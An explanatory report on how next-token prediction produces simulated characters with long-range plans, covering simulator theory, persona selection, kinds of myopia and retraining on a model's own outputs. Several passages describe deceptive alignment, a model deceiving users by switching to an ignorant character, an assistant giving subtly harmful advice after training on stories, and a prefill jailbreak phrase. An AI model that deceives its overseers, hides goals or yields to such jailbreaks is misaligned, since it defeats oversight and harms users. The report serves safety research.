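# How next-token prediction, a short-sighted training objective, produces simulations of agents with long-range plans

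## What a language model is trained to do

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for everything that might come next. Developers train it by adjusting the network, over trillions of words, until its probabilities fit existing text. Chatbots, coding assistants and the AI agents that carry out long tasks on a computer all start from such a network. The training is short-sighted because it scores one small prediction at a time. Yet the text the model produces can contain characters who plan months ahead, keep secrets and work toward a goal. AI safety researchers have debated since 2022 how this happens and whether the network itself has any plans.

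### Tokens and probabilities

Before a model can process text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks, emojis and the like (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, 2023). Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. One small research model, a version of OLMo-2 with about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, 2026).

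A language model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. After "She put the kettle", a decent model gives most of the probability to "on", a little to "down" or "back", and next to nothing to "parliament". The probability of the next token given all the tokens before it is written $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$. Those earlier tokens are called the context, which can be very long, though the probabilities only cover the next token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two models that accept a million tokens of context.

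### The pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developers collect a fixed body of text, such as books, news articles, code and forum threads. At every position in it, the training software compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The resulting score is the loss, and lower is better:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

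Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model gave that token based on the tokens before it. The negative logarithm turns this probability into a penalty. The penalty is 0 if the model gave the true token a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave 1/2, and 4.6 if it gave 1/100. A model that spread its probability evenly over 100,278 tokens would receive a penalty of about 11.5 at every position.

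The software adds up these penalties over a large batch of text, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the total, makes those changes, and repeats the process with the next batch. The smaller of the two DeepSeek-V4 models was trained on 32 trillion tokens, in batches of 75.5 million for most of the run.

Because the loss is logarithmic, overconfidence raises it. Suppose that "She put the kettle" is followed by "on" in nine texts out of ten and by "down" in the tenth. A model that gives these tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 0.47, because its loss is so high when "down" appears. The loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each token really follows. People are often wrong and sometimes lie, and the loss has no separate term for truth, so a good predictor has to expect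 errors and lies about as often as they occur in the text.

Some developers now add a second prediction to each step. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) describes the general method, in which extra output layers predict tokens further along in the text. DeepSeek uses it to predict one token further ahead, and weights the loss from this prediction at 0.3 for most of training and 0.1 near the end. The correct tokens still come from the same stored text, so the addition changes little for the purposes of this report.

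### True text in training, the model's own text in use

During pretraining, the context always comes from the real document. Suppose the document reads "She put the kettle down and left the house", and after "kettle" the model gave "on" a probability of 90%. Training penalizes the model for this, and the next context contains "down", the document's word, rather than the model's guess. Machine-learning researchers call this teacher forcing. It makes training fast because the software has the whole document from the start and can score all positions in parallel. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) shows that this takes little code, because the list of right answers is the input text shifted by one place.

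When someone uses the model, software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the model again on the longer text. If the draw gives "on", the story probably continues with tea, but if it gives "down", the woman may be on her way out of the house. Each drawn token becomes part of the input for every later prediction, whereas in pretraining the document supplied all the input.

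In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) insist on distinguishing training, where a model predicts each token from correct text, from use, where it predicts from its own output. Critics of next-token prediction often conflate the two. A familiar criticism is that small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is above 86%. This calculation applies to use and leaves open whether the model learned to predict well from correct text. A model that did might still recover if other software checked its output and backed up after a mistake.

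In pretraining, a model's predictions cannot change the text on which its later predictions are scored. The model cannot lower its loss by steering a story toward an ending that is easy to predict, because the ending is already written. This is the main reason for calling the training "myopic", though the word has several meanings, and some fit the trained model better than others.

Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent, first with worked examples of good answers and then with rewards for answers the model writes itself. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model whose developers published every stage, reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, and later worked examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The reward in reinforcement learning can depend on a whole answer, so the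 argument about texts whose endings are already written does not apply to it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) notes that post-training grew substantially during 2025.

### The puzzle

Each term in the pretraining loss scores the prediction of a single token, so no term measures whether an argument reaches its conclusion or whether a chess opening leads to a decent middlegame. Models nonetheless write arguments, games and plans that stay coherent over thousands of tokens.

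Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, before any post-training, continue a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job as vice president. In the finished passage, David has been quietly pursuing the same job for months. He weighs their friendship against his own ambitions, chooses the latter, and writes a reference lukewarm enough to leave Linda with a slim chance. David has a motive, hides it, and acts on it. The word "lukewarm" makes sense only given what he wants, but the software still drew it from a list of probabilities for the next token, as it did every other word the model added.

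Part of the answer is that accurate prediction is harder than it sounds. Marks and colleagues point out that a language model needs the method of long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and the rules of chess to continue many different chess games. To continue a story about an ambitious man, it needs some model of what ambitious men do. The rest of the answer is that, by the chain rule of probability, one-step predictions multiply to give a probability for a whole text.

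### Objective, model and character

David's story also helps to separate three things that ordinary talk about AI tends to merge.

The training objective is the formula above, which scores predictions on stored text. Training had finished before anyone typed Linda's name. The trained model is the resulting network, a very large set of numbers that turns a context into probabilities for the next token. In this role it is a predictor, and some authors call it a simulator. David is a simulated character, which the same authors call a simulacrum. He exists only in the text the model produces when someone runs it.

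The character David wants to be vice president, but that doesn't mean the model wants him to get the job. Given a different opening, the same network would continue a story in which Linda sees through him and gets the job instead. David also has no desire to lower the model's prediction error.

A low loss is evidence that a model predicts well on text like its training text, but it is little evidence of what goes on inside the network. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists several things a pretrained model might be: a loose collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world, an agent that tries to maximise its accuracy over the long run, or a deceptive agent that predicts well for now because it is after power. All of these could score well in training and then behave very differently in new situations. So the fact that developers trained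 a model to predict does not establish that it aims to predict, let alone that it has no other aims.

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to illustrate the gap between model and character. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The character in the dialogue talks as if it had an object in mind from the start, but the model need not have settled on one. It produces each answer to fit the previous answers. If the player gives up, asks for the object, and regenerates the reply several times, the chatbot will sometimes name different objects, all consistent with the game so far. A person who had really chosen an object would name the same one each time. Shanahan and colleagues add that a chatbot can avoid this problem by writing the object down in a hidden note, as systems that reason in text before answering can do. The object is then in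 the context, where later predictions can draw on it.

Shanahan and colleagues go further and hold that the underlying simulator has no agency, beliefs or goals of its own. This is a common view of models that have only been pretrained. Marks and colleagues are less sure about models after post-training, and one of their experiments shows why. They wrote a user message that offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and cut it off just before the result, so that the model had to continue the user's words rather than speak as the assistant. One task was of a kind the assistant favours, and the other was of a kind it strongly avoids. In the example they print, the model gave a probability of 88% to the side of the coin that brings the favoured task and 1% to the other. The bias held across 50 versions of the message. The pretrained model underlying Claude Sonnet 4.5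 mostly stayed near even odds.

Something about the assistant character had affected the model's predictions about a coin. The experiment cannot show whether the model itself has a preference or the character is only appearing where nobody asked for it, and Marks and colleagues do not consider their observations of this sort strong evidence either way. The result is a reason to be careful about applying claims about pretrained models to the assistants that people use.

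### Where the discussion began

The terms "simulator" and "simulacra" come from "Simulators", an essay that a writer using the name janus published online in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. Earlier writers on AI risk had mostly imagined a system with a built-in goal. Janus proposed that a model which has learned only to predict text differs because it can produce agents with all kinds of goals without sharing any of them. Shanahan and colleagues adopted the terms in 2023, and Marks and colleagues credit the essay as one source of their view.

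Early in 2023, Hubinger and colleagues based a safety proposal on this idea. They suggested that a predictor with no long-range aims might be safe to use for research that is too hard or too slow for people alone, including AI safety research. They assume that the model makes each prediction as accurate as it can and never chooses an early output to make later ones easier to predict. They write that such a model would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. They argue separately about whether pretraining is likely to produce such a model.

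## How one-step prediction reproduces long-range plans

The chain rule of probability connects single tokens to whole texts. The probability of a three-token text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two. For a text of $T$ tokens:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

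The rule holds for any text and any probabilities, so a predictor that gets every factor on the right-hand side exactly correct also gets the left-hand side correct for every possible text. Suppose that in one wedding story out of a thousand, the best man spends forty pages working his way into the family and then steals the ring. If a perfect predictor produces wedding stories one token at a time, about one in a thousand will contain the theft, preceded by the forty pages of preparation.

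Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the losses on individual tokens add up to the negative log probability of the whole document. This total is the pretraining loss. Training scores each token separately, but a model can reach the lowest possible total only by also getting the long-range patterns right.

### A schemer in two moves

A planner's next move depends on its plan, so predicting that move well requires some estimate of the planner's goal.

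Suppose a large collection of stories has two types of speaker, patient schemers and ordinary people, without labelling them. Each speaker may open with a gift and may then ask for a favour. For simplicity, assume that each move is a single token and that the chance of asking for a favour depends only on the speaker's type.

| | Schemer | Ordinary person |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all speakers | 0.2 | 0.8 |
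| Chance of opening with a gift | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chance of then asking a favour | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Among 1,000 speakers, 180 of the 200 schemers and 240 of the 800 ordinary people open with a gift. That makes 420 gifts, so the right forecast for a gift is 0.42. Once the gift appears in the text, the probability that the speaker is a schemer rises from 0.2 to 180/420, or about 0.43.

Of the people who gave a gift, 162 of the 180 schemers and 24 of the 240 ordinary people go on to ask for a favour. The correct probability to predict for this request after a gift is therefore 186/420, or about 0.44. If the person does ask, the probability that they are a schemer rises again, to 162/186, or about 0.87.

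By the chain rule, the predictor's probability for a gift followed by a request for a favour is the product of its two forecasts, 0.42 × 0.443 = 0.186. This is the right probability for the two-move scheme, since 186 of the 1,000 speakers follow it, and the predictor reaches it by forecasting only one move at a time.

Across all speakers, 26% ask a favour, so a predictor that ignored the gift would forecast 0.26 whether or not there had been one. Its average loss on the move after a gift would be 0.76, compared with 0.69 for a predictor that takes the gift into account. The one-step loss alone therefore pushes training toward linking the gift to the favour, and with it toward some estimate of who is speaking.

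The predictor uses the schemer's aim only to forecast the next word, and never schemes itself. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) similarly defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as values and style, that persist across one speaker's texts. Because these characteristics persist, inferring them makes the speaker's next words easier to predict.

### How sampled text settles on a character

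In a stored story, the speaker was a schemer or an ordinary person from the start, but when the model produces a new story, nobody has decided which the speaker is. After the gift, the predictor's forecasts combine what a schemer would do next, weighted at 43%, with what an ordinary person would do, weighted at 57%, and the software draws the next move from that mixture.

In 44% of runs the draw is a favour, and the probability of a schemer rises to 0.87. In the other 56% it falls to 0.08. A second favour, with the same chances as the first, would raise it from 0.87 to 0.98. Averaged over many runs, the probability stays at 0.43, its value after the gift, but each run moves toward one character or the other. Over a long enough text, about 43% of these runs settle on a schemer, the same share as in the stored stories that open with a gift.

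This also explains why the chatbot in the game of twenty questions can name a different object when the player regenerates its answer. Each of its earlier replies narrows the possibilities, but several objects can still fit them all at the end.

Real text is far messier than this example, with thousands of overlapping types of character and plans that run over many pages. The example also doesn't show how a network computes its forecasts. A network can produce the same outputs as if it stored a number labelled "schemer" without actually storing one. No model predicts perfectly, either. If a network can't infer a chess grandmaster's plan, it will spread its probability over several plausible moves, and the player it simulates will be weaker than a grandmaster.

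### One predictor, many goals

Janus's simulator account rests on the distinction between the predictor and the characters it simulates. "Simulators" compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern every animal and machine without sharing their aims. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student, not to the laws of physics, which also govern the students who pass. Similarly, a language model's wrong answer may reflect the character that the prompt produced, and a different prompt may get the right answer.

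Janus gives several reasons not to describe the predictor itself as an agent pursuing a goal. The people in its training text want incompatible things, and most of them pursue their aims clumsily. Many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, are not part of anyone's plan. When the context leaves the next token uncertain, the loss rewards spreading probability across the plausible tokens, whereas an agent with a goal would normally pick the best option.

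According to what janus calls the prediction orthogonality thesis, a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any goal, well or badly, up to the limit of the model's own ability. The name comes from the orthogonality thesis, an older idea in AI safety that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) illustrates janus's thesis with the hero of a story. The hero would be better off without enemies, but stories tend to have them, so a model that predicts the story accurately will supply them. The model's output can thus work against the character it is simulating.

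Hubinger and colleagues think the thesis is basically right. It is hard to dispute as a claim about what is possible: if someone's behaviour is predictable, a good enough predictor can predict it, whatever that person wants. In the schemer example, the same arithmetic produces the con artist and the honest friend. But the thesis assumes a model "whose objective is prediction", and a low loss doesn't prove that a trained network has that objective. The thesis also leaves open which characters a model will simulate by default, which depends on the training text and the prompt.

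*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people confuse levels of description when they dismiss an AI as a "next-token predictor," as if predicting tokens ruled out reasoning or planning. At the level where an AI predicts its next token, a human predicts the next piece of sensory data, and few people would say that this is all a human does.

### Is prediction really simulation?

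Bereska and Gavves also make a stronger claim, the "simulator hypothesis", that with enough optimisation a text predictor will simulate the causal processes that produced the text. Critics of the simulator account have good counterexamples. One uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters and is practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a web page shows a hash, followed by the text it came from. The person who made the page started with the text, computed the hash in an instant, and pasted the two in the opposite order. A predictor reads the hash first, so it would have to reverse the function to predict the text, and simulating the person would not help. A page that gives the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes, poses the same kind of problem.

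These cases show that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, and that the best way to predict it may have little to do with how the author wrote it. They also count against the conclusion some readers drew from "Simulators" that language models could never outdo people because they only simulate people. Better prediction continues to lower the loss even after the model is as clever as the author. Current models already know more than any single person who contributed to their training text.

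Defenders of the essay answer that it makes a weaker claim. On their reading, the simulation is the growing text, and each new token moves it forward one step, as a physics simulation moves forward by a fraction of a second. The model can compute that step in any way. The hash is not a counterexample to this weaker claim, but the claim also explains less. A chess program that looks several moves ahead also moves a game forward step by step, and calling it a simulator doesn't help predict how it will play.

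It is still a useful rule of thumb to predict a pretrained model's output by asking what person or process most likely produced the text so far, and what would come next from the same source. The rule works well when the model is continuing a story about an ambitious colleague and badly when it is factoring large numbers. The chain-rule argument doesn't depend on this dispute, because it concerns only the probabilities and holds however the network computes them.

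### One author or a whole world?

If language models simulate anything, Hubinger and colleagues find it implausible that more capable ones simulate only the author of the text. What people write depends heavily on what is going on around them, and human behaviour isn't even well defined without an environment. To predict a war reporter's next paragraph, for example, a model has to represent something about the war.

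They expect a model to simulate the author's immediate surroundings fairly closely and distant events only roughly, since the gains in accuracy shrink as the simulation gets larger. For example, whether the schemer asks for a favour on Tuesday or waits until Friday depends on how the victim took the gift, so predicting the schemer also requires predicting the victim.

### Do small errors ruin long plans?

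The chain-rule argument assumes that every step is exactly right, but real models make small errors that add up. Suppose a model's loss is on average 0.001 per token higher than a perfect predictor's, so the probability it assigns to the true token is about 0.1% too low. Over 10,000 tokens the difference in loss adds up to 10, and the probability the model assigns to a typical real text of that length is too low by a factor of about 22,000.

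The missing probability has gone to other texts, which may be just as coherent. They might differ from real texts only in using "however" a little too often. The calculation limits how closely long outputs can match the training text overall, but it doesn't show whether their plots still make sense.

Sampling adds a more specific risk, because each sampled token becomes evidence for the next prediction. If the model mistakenly has an ordinary character ask an odd favour, the text now looks more like a story about a schemer, and the model continues it as one. People exploit this to get harmful answers from AI assistants. Marks and colleagues note that a common trick is to write the beginning of the assistant's reply, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help you". A refusal would be out of character after that opening.

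Slips don't always grow. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model got this right in its reasoning, but its reply began by calling the sum incorrect, then reversed itself in the next line and apologised for the confusion. Marks and colleagues attribute the false start to a strong bias toward answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. People correct themselves in writing too, so a good predictor should assign some probability to corrections. Long outputs can drift, but the simple calculation in which one error spoils everything after it is too pessimistic.

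### The assistant as a character

The early simulator account dealt mostly with characters that come and go with the text. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a newer view, in which post-training and system prompts (standing instructions a company places before a conversation) shape one lasting character, the helpful assistant. On this view, the model by default predicts what that character would say.

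Marks and colleagues call their version the persona selection model. They claim that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. In their account, post-training then refines the model's picture of one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves.

According to the persona selection model, training a model on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer, just as a gift makes it more likely that the speaker is a schemer. In the strictest version of this idea, further training only shifts probability among characters the model could already simulate. Marks and colleagues think this version is probably too strong.

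This idea helps explain some strange results. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then produced statements about wanting to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. A programmer who slips flaws into other people's software is more likely than most to be malicious, even though a security flaw doesn't itself imply a wish to harm anyone. When the researchers changed the training requests to explicitly ask for insecure code, these statements disappeared. A programmer who writes insecure code on request is following instructions, which is little evidence of malice.

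Studies of networks' internal activity support the same conclusion. Persona vectors are patterns of this activity that correspond to character traits, and researchers can strengthen a trait by adding its vector while the model runs. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted such vectors from early in pretraining and found that they still steered the fully post-trained model. This suggests that post-training reuses traits the model has already learned to represent. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, and so easier to find.

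### What the assistant picks up from stories

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether an assistant takes on traits from stories whose characters are all human. One experiment used 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper gives good advice until the other person becomes insulting, then switches to subtly harmful advice while remaining friendly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the stories, then had another AI model play a user and ask for advice on new topics, such as medicine and home safety. The assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user turned rude and in none in which the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice 0.9% of the time when the user turned rude.

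In another experiment, the characters' feelings appeared only in the narration. A helper's fingers might pause over the keyboard when someone mentions a spreadsheet, though the helper says nothing about it and gives good advice. After training on such stories, the model Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 16% of the time. The rate was 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories in which the helper seemed to enjoy spreadsheets. The model had inferred an attitude that no character stated, and its assistant acted on that attitude when choosing between tasks.

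The researchers also tested which characters influenced the assistant most. They mixed stories about helpful people with stories about dismissive ones and gave each group a pointless habit. When someone told them not to do something, the helpful characters started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. To control for the choice of animal, the researchers also ran the experiment with the habits swapped. The assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a system prompt told the assistant to be dismissive, it picked up the dismissive characters' habit more often. The gap was much smaller, about 30% against 20%, when the researchers replaced the dismissive characters with polite people asking for help.

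A character's university also affected how often GPT-4.1's assistant adopted that character's habits. The stories were identical except for the university named on a character's sweatshirt, mug or diploma. The assistant adopted the habits of characters from elite universities such as Harvard 49.6% of the time, and those of characters from less prestigious ones 21.7% of the time, though nobody had trained it to see itself as a Harvard graduate.

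These results support the idea that the model predicts the assistant partly by its likeness to people in text. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that training selects one particular character, because a story about Alex, who talks about bees, is no evidence about what a separate character called the Assistant would do. *Story Imprinting* itself suggests a possible conflict with the persona selection model. The models seem to have learned that helpful characters in general have this habit, and applied it to the assistant because it is a helpful character. That fits the suggestion in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that an assistant may combine many people's traits, including some that its developers never intended.

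### Is there anything behind the character?

Even if the assistant is a character, the model might also have aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the characters. At the other end, the model has alien goals and wears the assistant as a mask. This view pictures the model as a "shoggoth", an H. P. Lovecraft monster that has become a popular image for language models.

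One of their observations counts against the strong shoggoth view. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation, it produced the technical data from the end of a programming notebook, as if the request had been a line in a file. Here the finished model behaved much like a pretrained one and showed no sign of a persistent goal. But the assistant can still affect text outside its own turns. In the coin-flip experiment described earlier, its preferences influenced words attributed to the user. And Claude Sonnet 4.5 changes the subject when someone has it continue a document with instructions for making anthrax, even though no assistant appears in the document.

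They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which post-training changes how the model chooses among characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a lying Alice. Or it could simulate an honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, so that the denial always comes from a character who really doesn't know. The system would then deceive its users even though none of its characters is dishonest, and checking only the characters' honesty would miss the problem.

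*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an online essay, accepts the persona selection model as roughly true of current systems but argues that it will fail for superintelligent ones, partly because of reinforcement learning. Models that reason in text before answering can draft an answer, write "wait", draft another, and keep the best. The character influences which drafts come up and which one wins. If a robot is making coffee and a baby is in the way, a kind character won't choose to kick the baby aside. But reinforcement learning can make the search itself more powerful, and that added power has little to do with the character. The essay also argues that the training text contains no real superintelligence to imitate, so the model would have to extrapolate, and its guess might have values that people would reject. A commenter replied that the model wouldn't suddenly start predicting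 "a superintelligence" from scratch, so traits reinforced throughout training would mostly persist.

The chain rule can't settle this argument, because it explains how a predictor reproduces plans like those in its training text, while reinforcement learning can reward plans that no one wrote down. It is unclear how much post-training adds. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They expect more post-training to leave more room for goals that belong to no character. As of February 2026, though, they had not found the character view any less useful for predicting what assistants do, despite the growth of post-training in 2025.

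## Three meanings of "myopic", and which of them training produces

A language model could be myopic because it doesn't predict the future, because it gives future results no weight, or because it ignores its own influence on the future. Pretraining on human text trains a model to think ahead and prepare for later tokens. It doesn't reward the model for influencing those tokens, but post-training that rewards whole answers does.

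AI safety writers have used "myopia" for all of this. *Myopia Mythology*, an online essay, describes it as "a cluster of things" with no solid definition. Another essay, *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (July 2023), splits the cluster into cognitive myopia, value myopia and consequence-blindness, and discusses which of them pretraining produces.

### A chess move, an easy word and a tempting forecast

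A model with cognitive myopia doesn't think about the future. Suppose the text is the record of a chess game and the next token is White's twentieth move. White chose that move after considering how Black might reply, so a model that can also work out the likely replies will predict it better. The model can't see the rest of the game when it makes its prediction, but a good guess about how the game continues still lowers the loss. Pretraining therefore discourages cognitive myopia, though a small network may lack the ability to look ahead.

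Value myopia means optimizing only the accuracy of the present prediction. We can test for it by examining what a model computes when the next token is easy to predict. In the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of Paris", predicting "is" takes almost no computation, while predicting "Paris" requires knowing where the tower stands. At "Tower", a value-myopic network would do only the computation needed to predict "is". Any other network might also use its spare capacity to look up the tower's location, which would help it predict "Paris" later.

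Pretraining favours the early look-up because of how attention works in transformers, the usual design for large language models. A transformer computes internal values at every token, and attention lets the computation at later tokens use them. When the model gives "Paris" too little probability, training traces the error back through attention and adjusts the computation at "Tower" as well. The 2023 essay cites research in which models retrieved facts about a noun as soon as it appeared. Researchers can block such adjustments to the computation at earlier tokens during training and measure how much worse the model predicts, a difference known as the myopia gap.

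A consequence-blind model chooses its prediction without regard to the effects of making it. Suppose a detective story has reached its last chapter. The rest is easy to predict if the butler confesses, but almost anything can follow if an unknown twin walks in. A model that chose its predictions to minimize total loss, and whose predictions could change the story, would have reason to overstate the chance of a confession. In pretraining, the text is already fixed, so overstating that chance would only make its predictions less accurate.

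People confuse looking up "Paris" early with overstating the confession because both serve later predictions. According to the essay, this is one of the most common confusions about myopia in language models. The look-up changes what the network has available later, while overstating the confession would be an attempt to change the text. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a predictor never chooses an early output to make later ones easier, which is consequence-blindness.

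These properties would block different kinds of bad behaviour. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goal later. This means giving something up now for a later gain, which a value-myopic model should have no reason to do. A consequence-blind model has no reason to gather resources or resist shutdown, since these are useful only for their effects. Pretraining doesn't favour value myopia, so the safety case for pretrained predictors rests mostly on consequence-blindness. But a consequence-blind model can still simulate characters who scheme for their own ends.

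### Oesterheld's toy model

Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher in game theory and decision theory, separated value myopia from consequence-blindness with a small model in a comment on the essay. Each training example is a triplet $(x, z_1, z_2)$. The model has to predict $z_1$ from $x$, and then $z_2$ from $x$ and $z_1$. A shared part $f$ reads $x$ and produces a summary $y$. One output part, $g_1$, uses the summary to predict $z_1$. Another, $g_2$, uses the summary and the true $z_1$ to predict $z_2$:

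$$y = f(x), \qquad \hat z_1 = g_1(y), \qquad \hat z_2 = g_2(y, z_1)$$

The hats mark predictions. Training adjusts $g_1$ only to lower the loss on $z_1$, and $g_2$ only to lower the loss on $z_2$, but it adjusts $f$ to lower both losses. In a transformer, $f$ corresponds roughly to the internal values available to later tokens, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ correspond roughly to the predictions made at an earlier and a later token.

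Oesterheld uses Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it, to show that training doesn't adjust $g_1$ to make $g_2$'s task easier. Let $z_1$ be the $x$-th Fibonacci number and $z_2$ the next one. Suppose $g_1$ is large enough to compute Fibonacci numbers and $g_2$ is not. For $x = 10$, the right answers are 55 and 89. If $g_1$ included the ninth number, 34, in the decimals of its answer, as 55.0000000000034, $g_2$ would only need to add 55 and 34. But $g_2$ receives the true $z_1$, which is 55 without the extra digits. Even if $g_2$ received $g_1$'s answer instead, training would adjust $g_1$ only on the loss for $z_1$, where the extra digits are an error.

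Steering fails for a similar reason. Suppose $z_1$ is 0 in half the examples and 1 in the other half. After a 0, $z_2$ is always 0, and after a 1 it depends on $x$ in a complicated way. If $g_1$ can't distinguish the two cases in advance, its best forecast is 50% each, for an average loss of 0.69. If it gave 0 a probability of 90% because $z_2$ is easier to predict after a 0, its average loss would rise to 1.20. The loss on $z_2$ would not change, because half the examples would still contain a 1.

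The shared part is different, because it serves both predictions. Suppose $x$ consists of two random binary digits, $z_1$ matches the first digit 70% of the time, and $z_2$ always matches the second. If $f$ has room to pass on only one digit, its choice determines the losses:

| What $f$ passes on | Loss on $z_1$ | Loss on $z_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit only | 0.61 | 0.69 | 1.30 |
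| Second digit only | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both digits, if there is room | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |

If $f$ has room for only one digit, training makes it drop the first, which makes its prediction of $z_1$ slightly worse and its prediction of $z_2$ much better. In this sense, the essay claims, a language model will sacrifice accuracy on the next token for accuracy further on. There is no trade-off when $f$ has room for both digits. Commenters on the essay said that real models, too, face the trade-off only when capacity is short.

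So $g_1$ is value-myopic, but $f$ is not. Training does not push either toward cognitive myopia. If the best way to predict $z_1$ is to work out $z_2$ first, as with a chess move and the reply to it, training pushes the model to do that.

Both $f$ and $g_1$ are consequence-blind, as Oesterheld concludes, but for $f$ this depends on pretraining always supplying the true text. If training instead gave $g_2$ the guess made by $g_1$ in place of the true $z_1$, and backpropagated errors on $z_2$ through that guess, it would push $f$ to make $g_1$'s guesses useful for predicting $z_2$, whether or not they were accurate.

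### When the data include the model's own text

The true text may come from a language model. The essay predicted that models would write or influence a growing share of later models' training data, and argued that consequence-blindness would then partly break down. One commenter objected that there is no loop when one model predicts another model's text.

Within a single training run, the objection is right. Text from an earlier model is as fixed as text from a person, and no prediction can change it. But the earlier model may be so similar to the one in training that the best guess about its words is whatever the new model would write itself. In the comment's analogy, you are predicting a clone of yourself, and consulting your own mind might be much easier than simulating the clone's. For a model that predicts this way, any of several answers could be correct, provided the model would give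 that answer itself. Such self-confirming answers are examples of fixed points.

This might happen even to a model trained only on human text. The essay reports that larger models often notice that a text comes from a language model, because sampled text drifts from what people write. A sceptical commenter replied that pretraining would penalise claims to be a language model unless the training text contained them, and asked for a reproducible demonstration. Others had seen the same behaviour, but the discussion produced only anecdotes.

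Developers also deliberately retrain models on their own output. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studies how this affects a predictor used as an agent. In one example, an expert trader can tell whether a stock is about to rise, but the records show only that the trader bought or sold and then made a profit. A model trained on these records predicts a profit after either action, because the expert's choice was good evidence about the stock. When the model picks "buy", its choice is not evidence about the stock, but it still predicts a profit. Retraining on the model's own trades and their actual results corrects this mistake.

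They tested the idea with a small transformer and a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, but part of it changed from game to game, so the model couldn't learn that part. It still predicted that the lock would open, as it always had for the experts. Retraining the model on its own attempts reduced a measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

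Retraining can also change what a model chooses, as Douglas and colleagues show with a card game. A player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Suppose the training data come from people who pick at random. They win a quarter of the games they start with a diamond, since they need two more diamonds, and half of those they start with a heart, so only a third of the winning games start with a diamond. A predictor that has to continue a winning game will therefore open with a diamond one time in three, as if a less competent player were going to take over after the first card, even though after a diamond it would play two more and be certain to win.

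The model now plays the game repeatedly, and we train it to predict only the games it wins. It wins every game it starts with a diamond and half of those it starts with a heart, so half of its wins start with a diamond. Another round of playing and retraining raises the share to two thirds, and the next to four fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on an optimal strategy in any finite game with a win-or-lose reward at the end, if the model starts with some chance of making every possible move. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, where a win scores 1 and a draw scores 0.5, two rounds of retraining raised their model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first.

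Each round is ordinary prediction on a fixed set of games, so no single round rewards steering. The selection happens between rounds, when someone throws away the lost games. Without that filter, retraining on the model's own games would leave its choices the same on average. Filtering leads the model to favour moves because they lead to wins. People may do some of this filtering by accident when they publish the model outputs they like and delete the rest.

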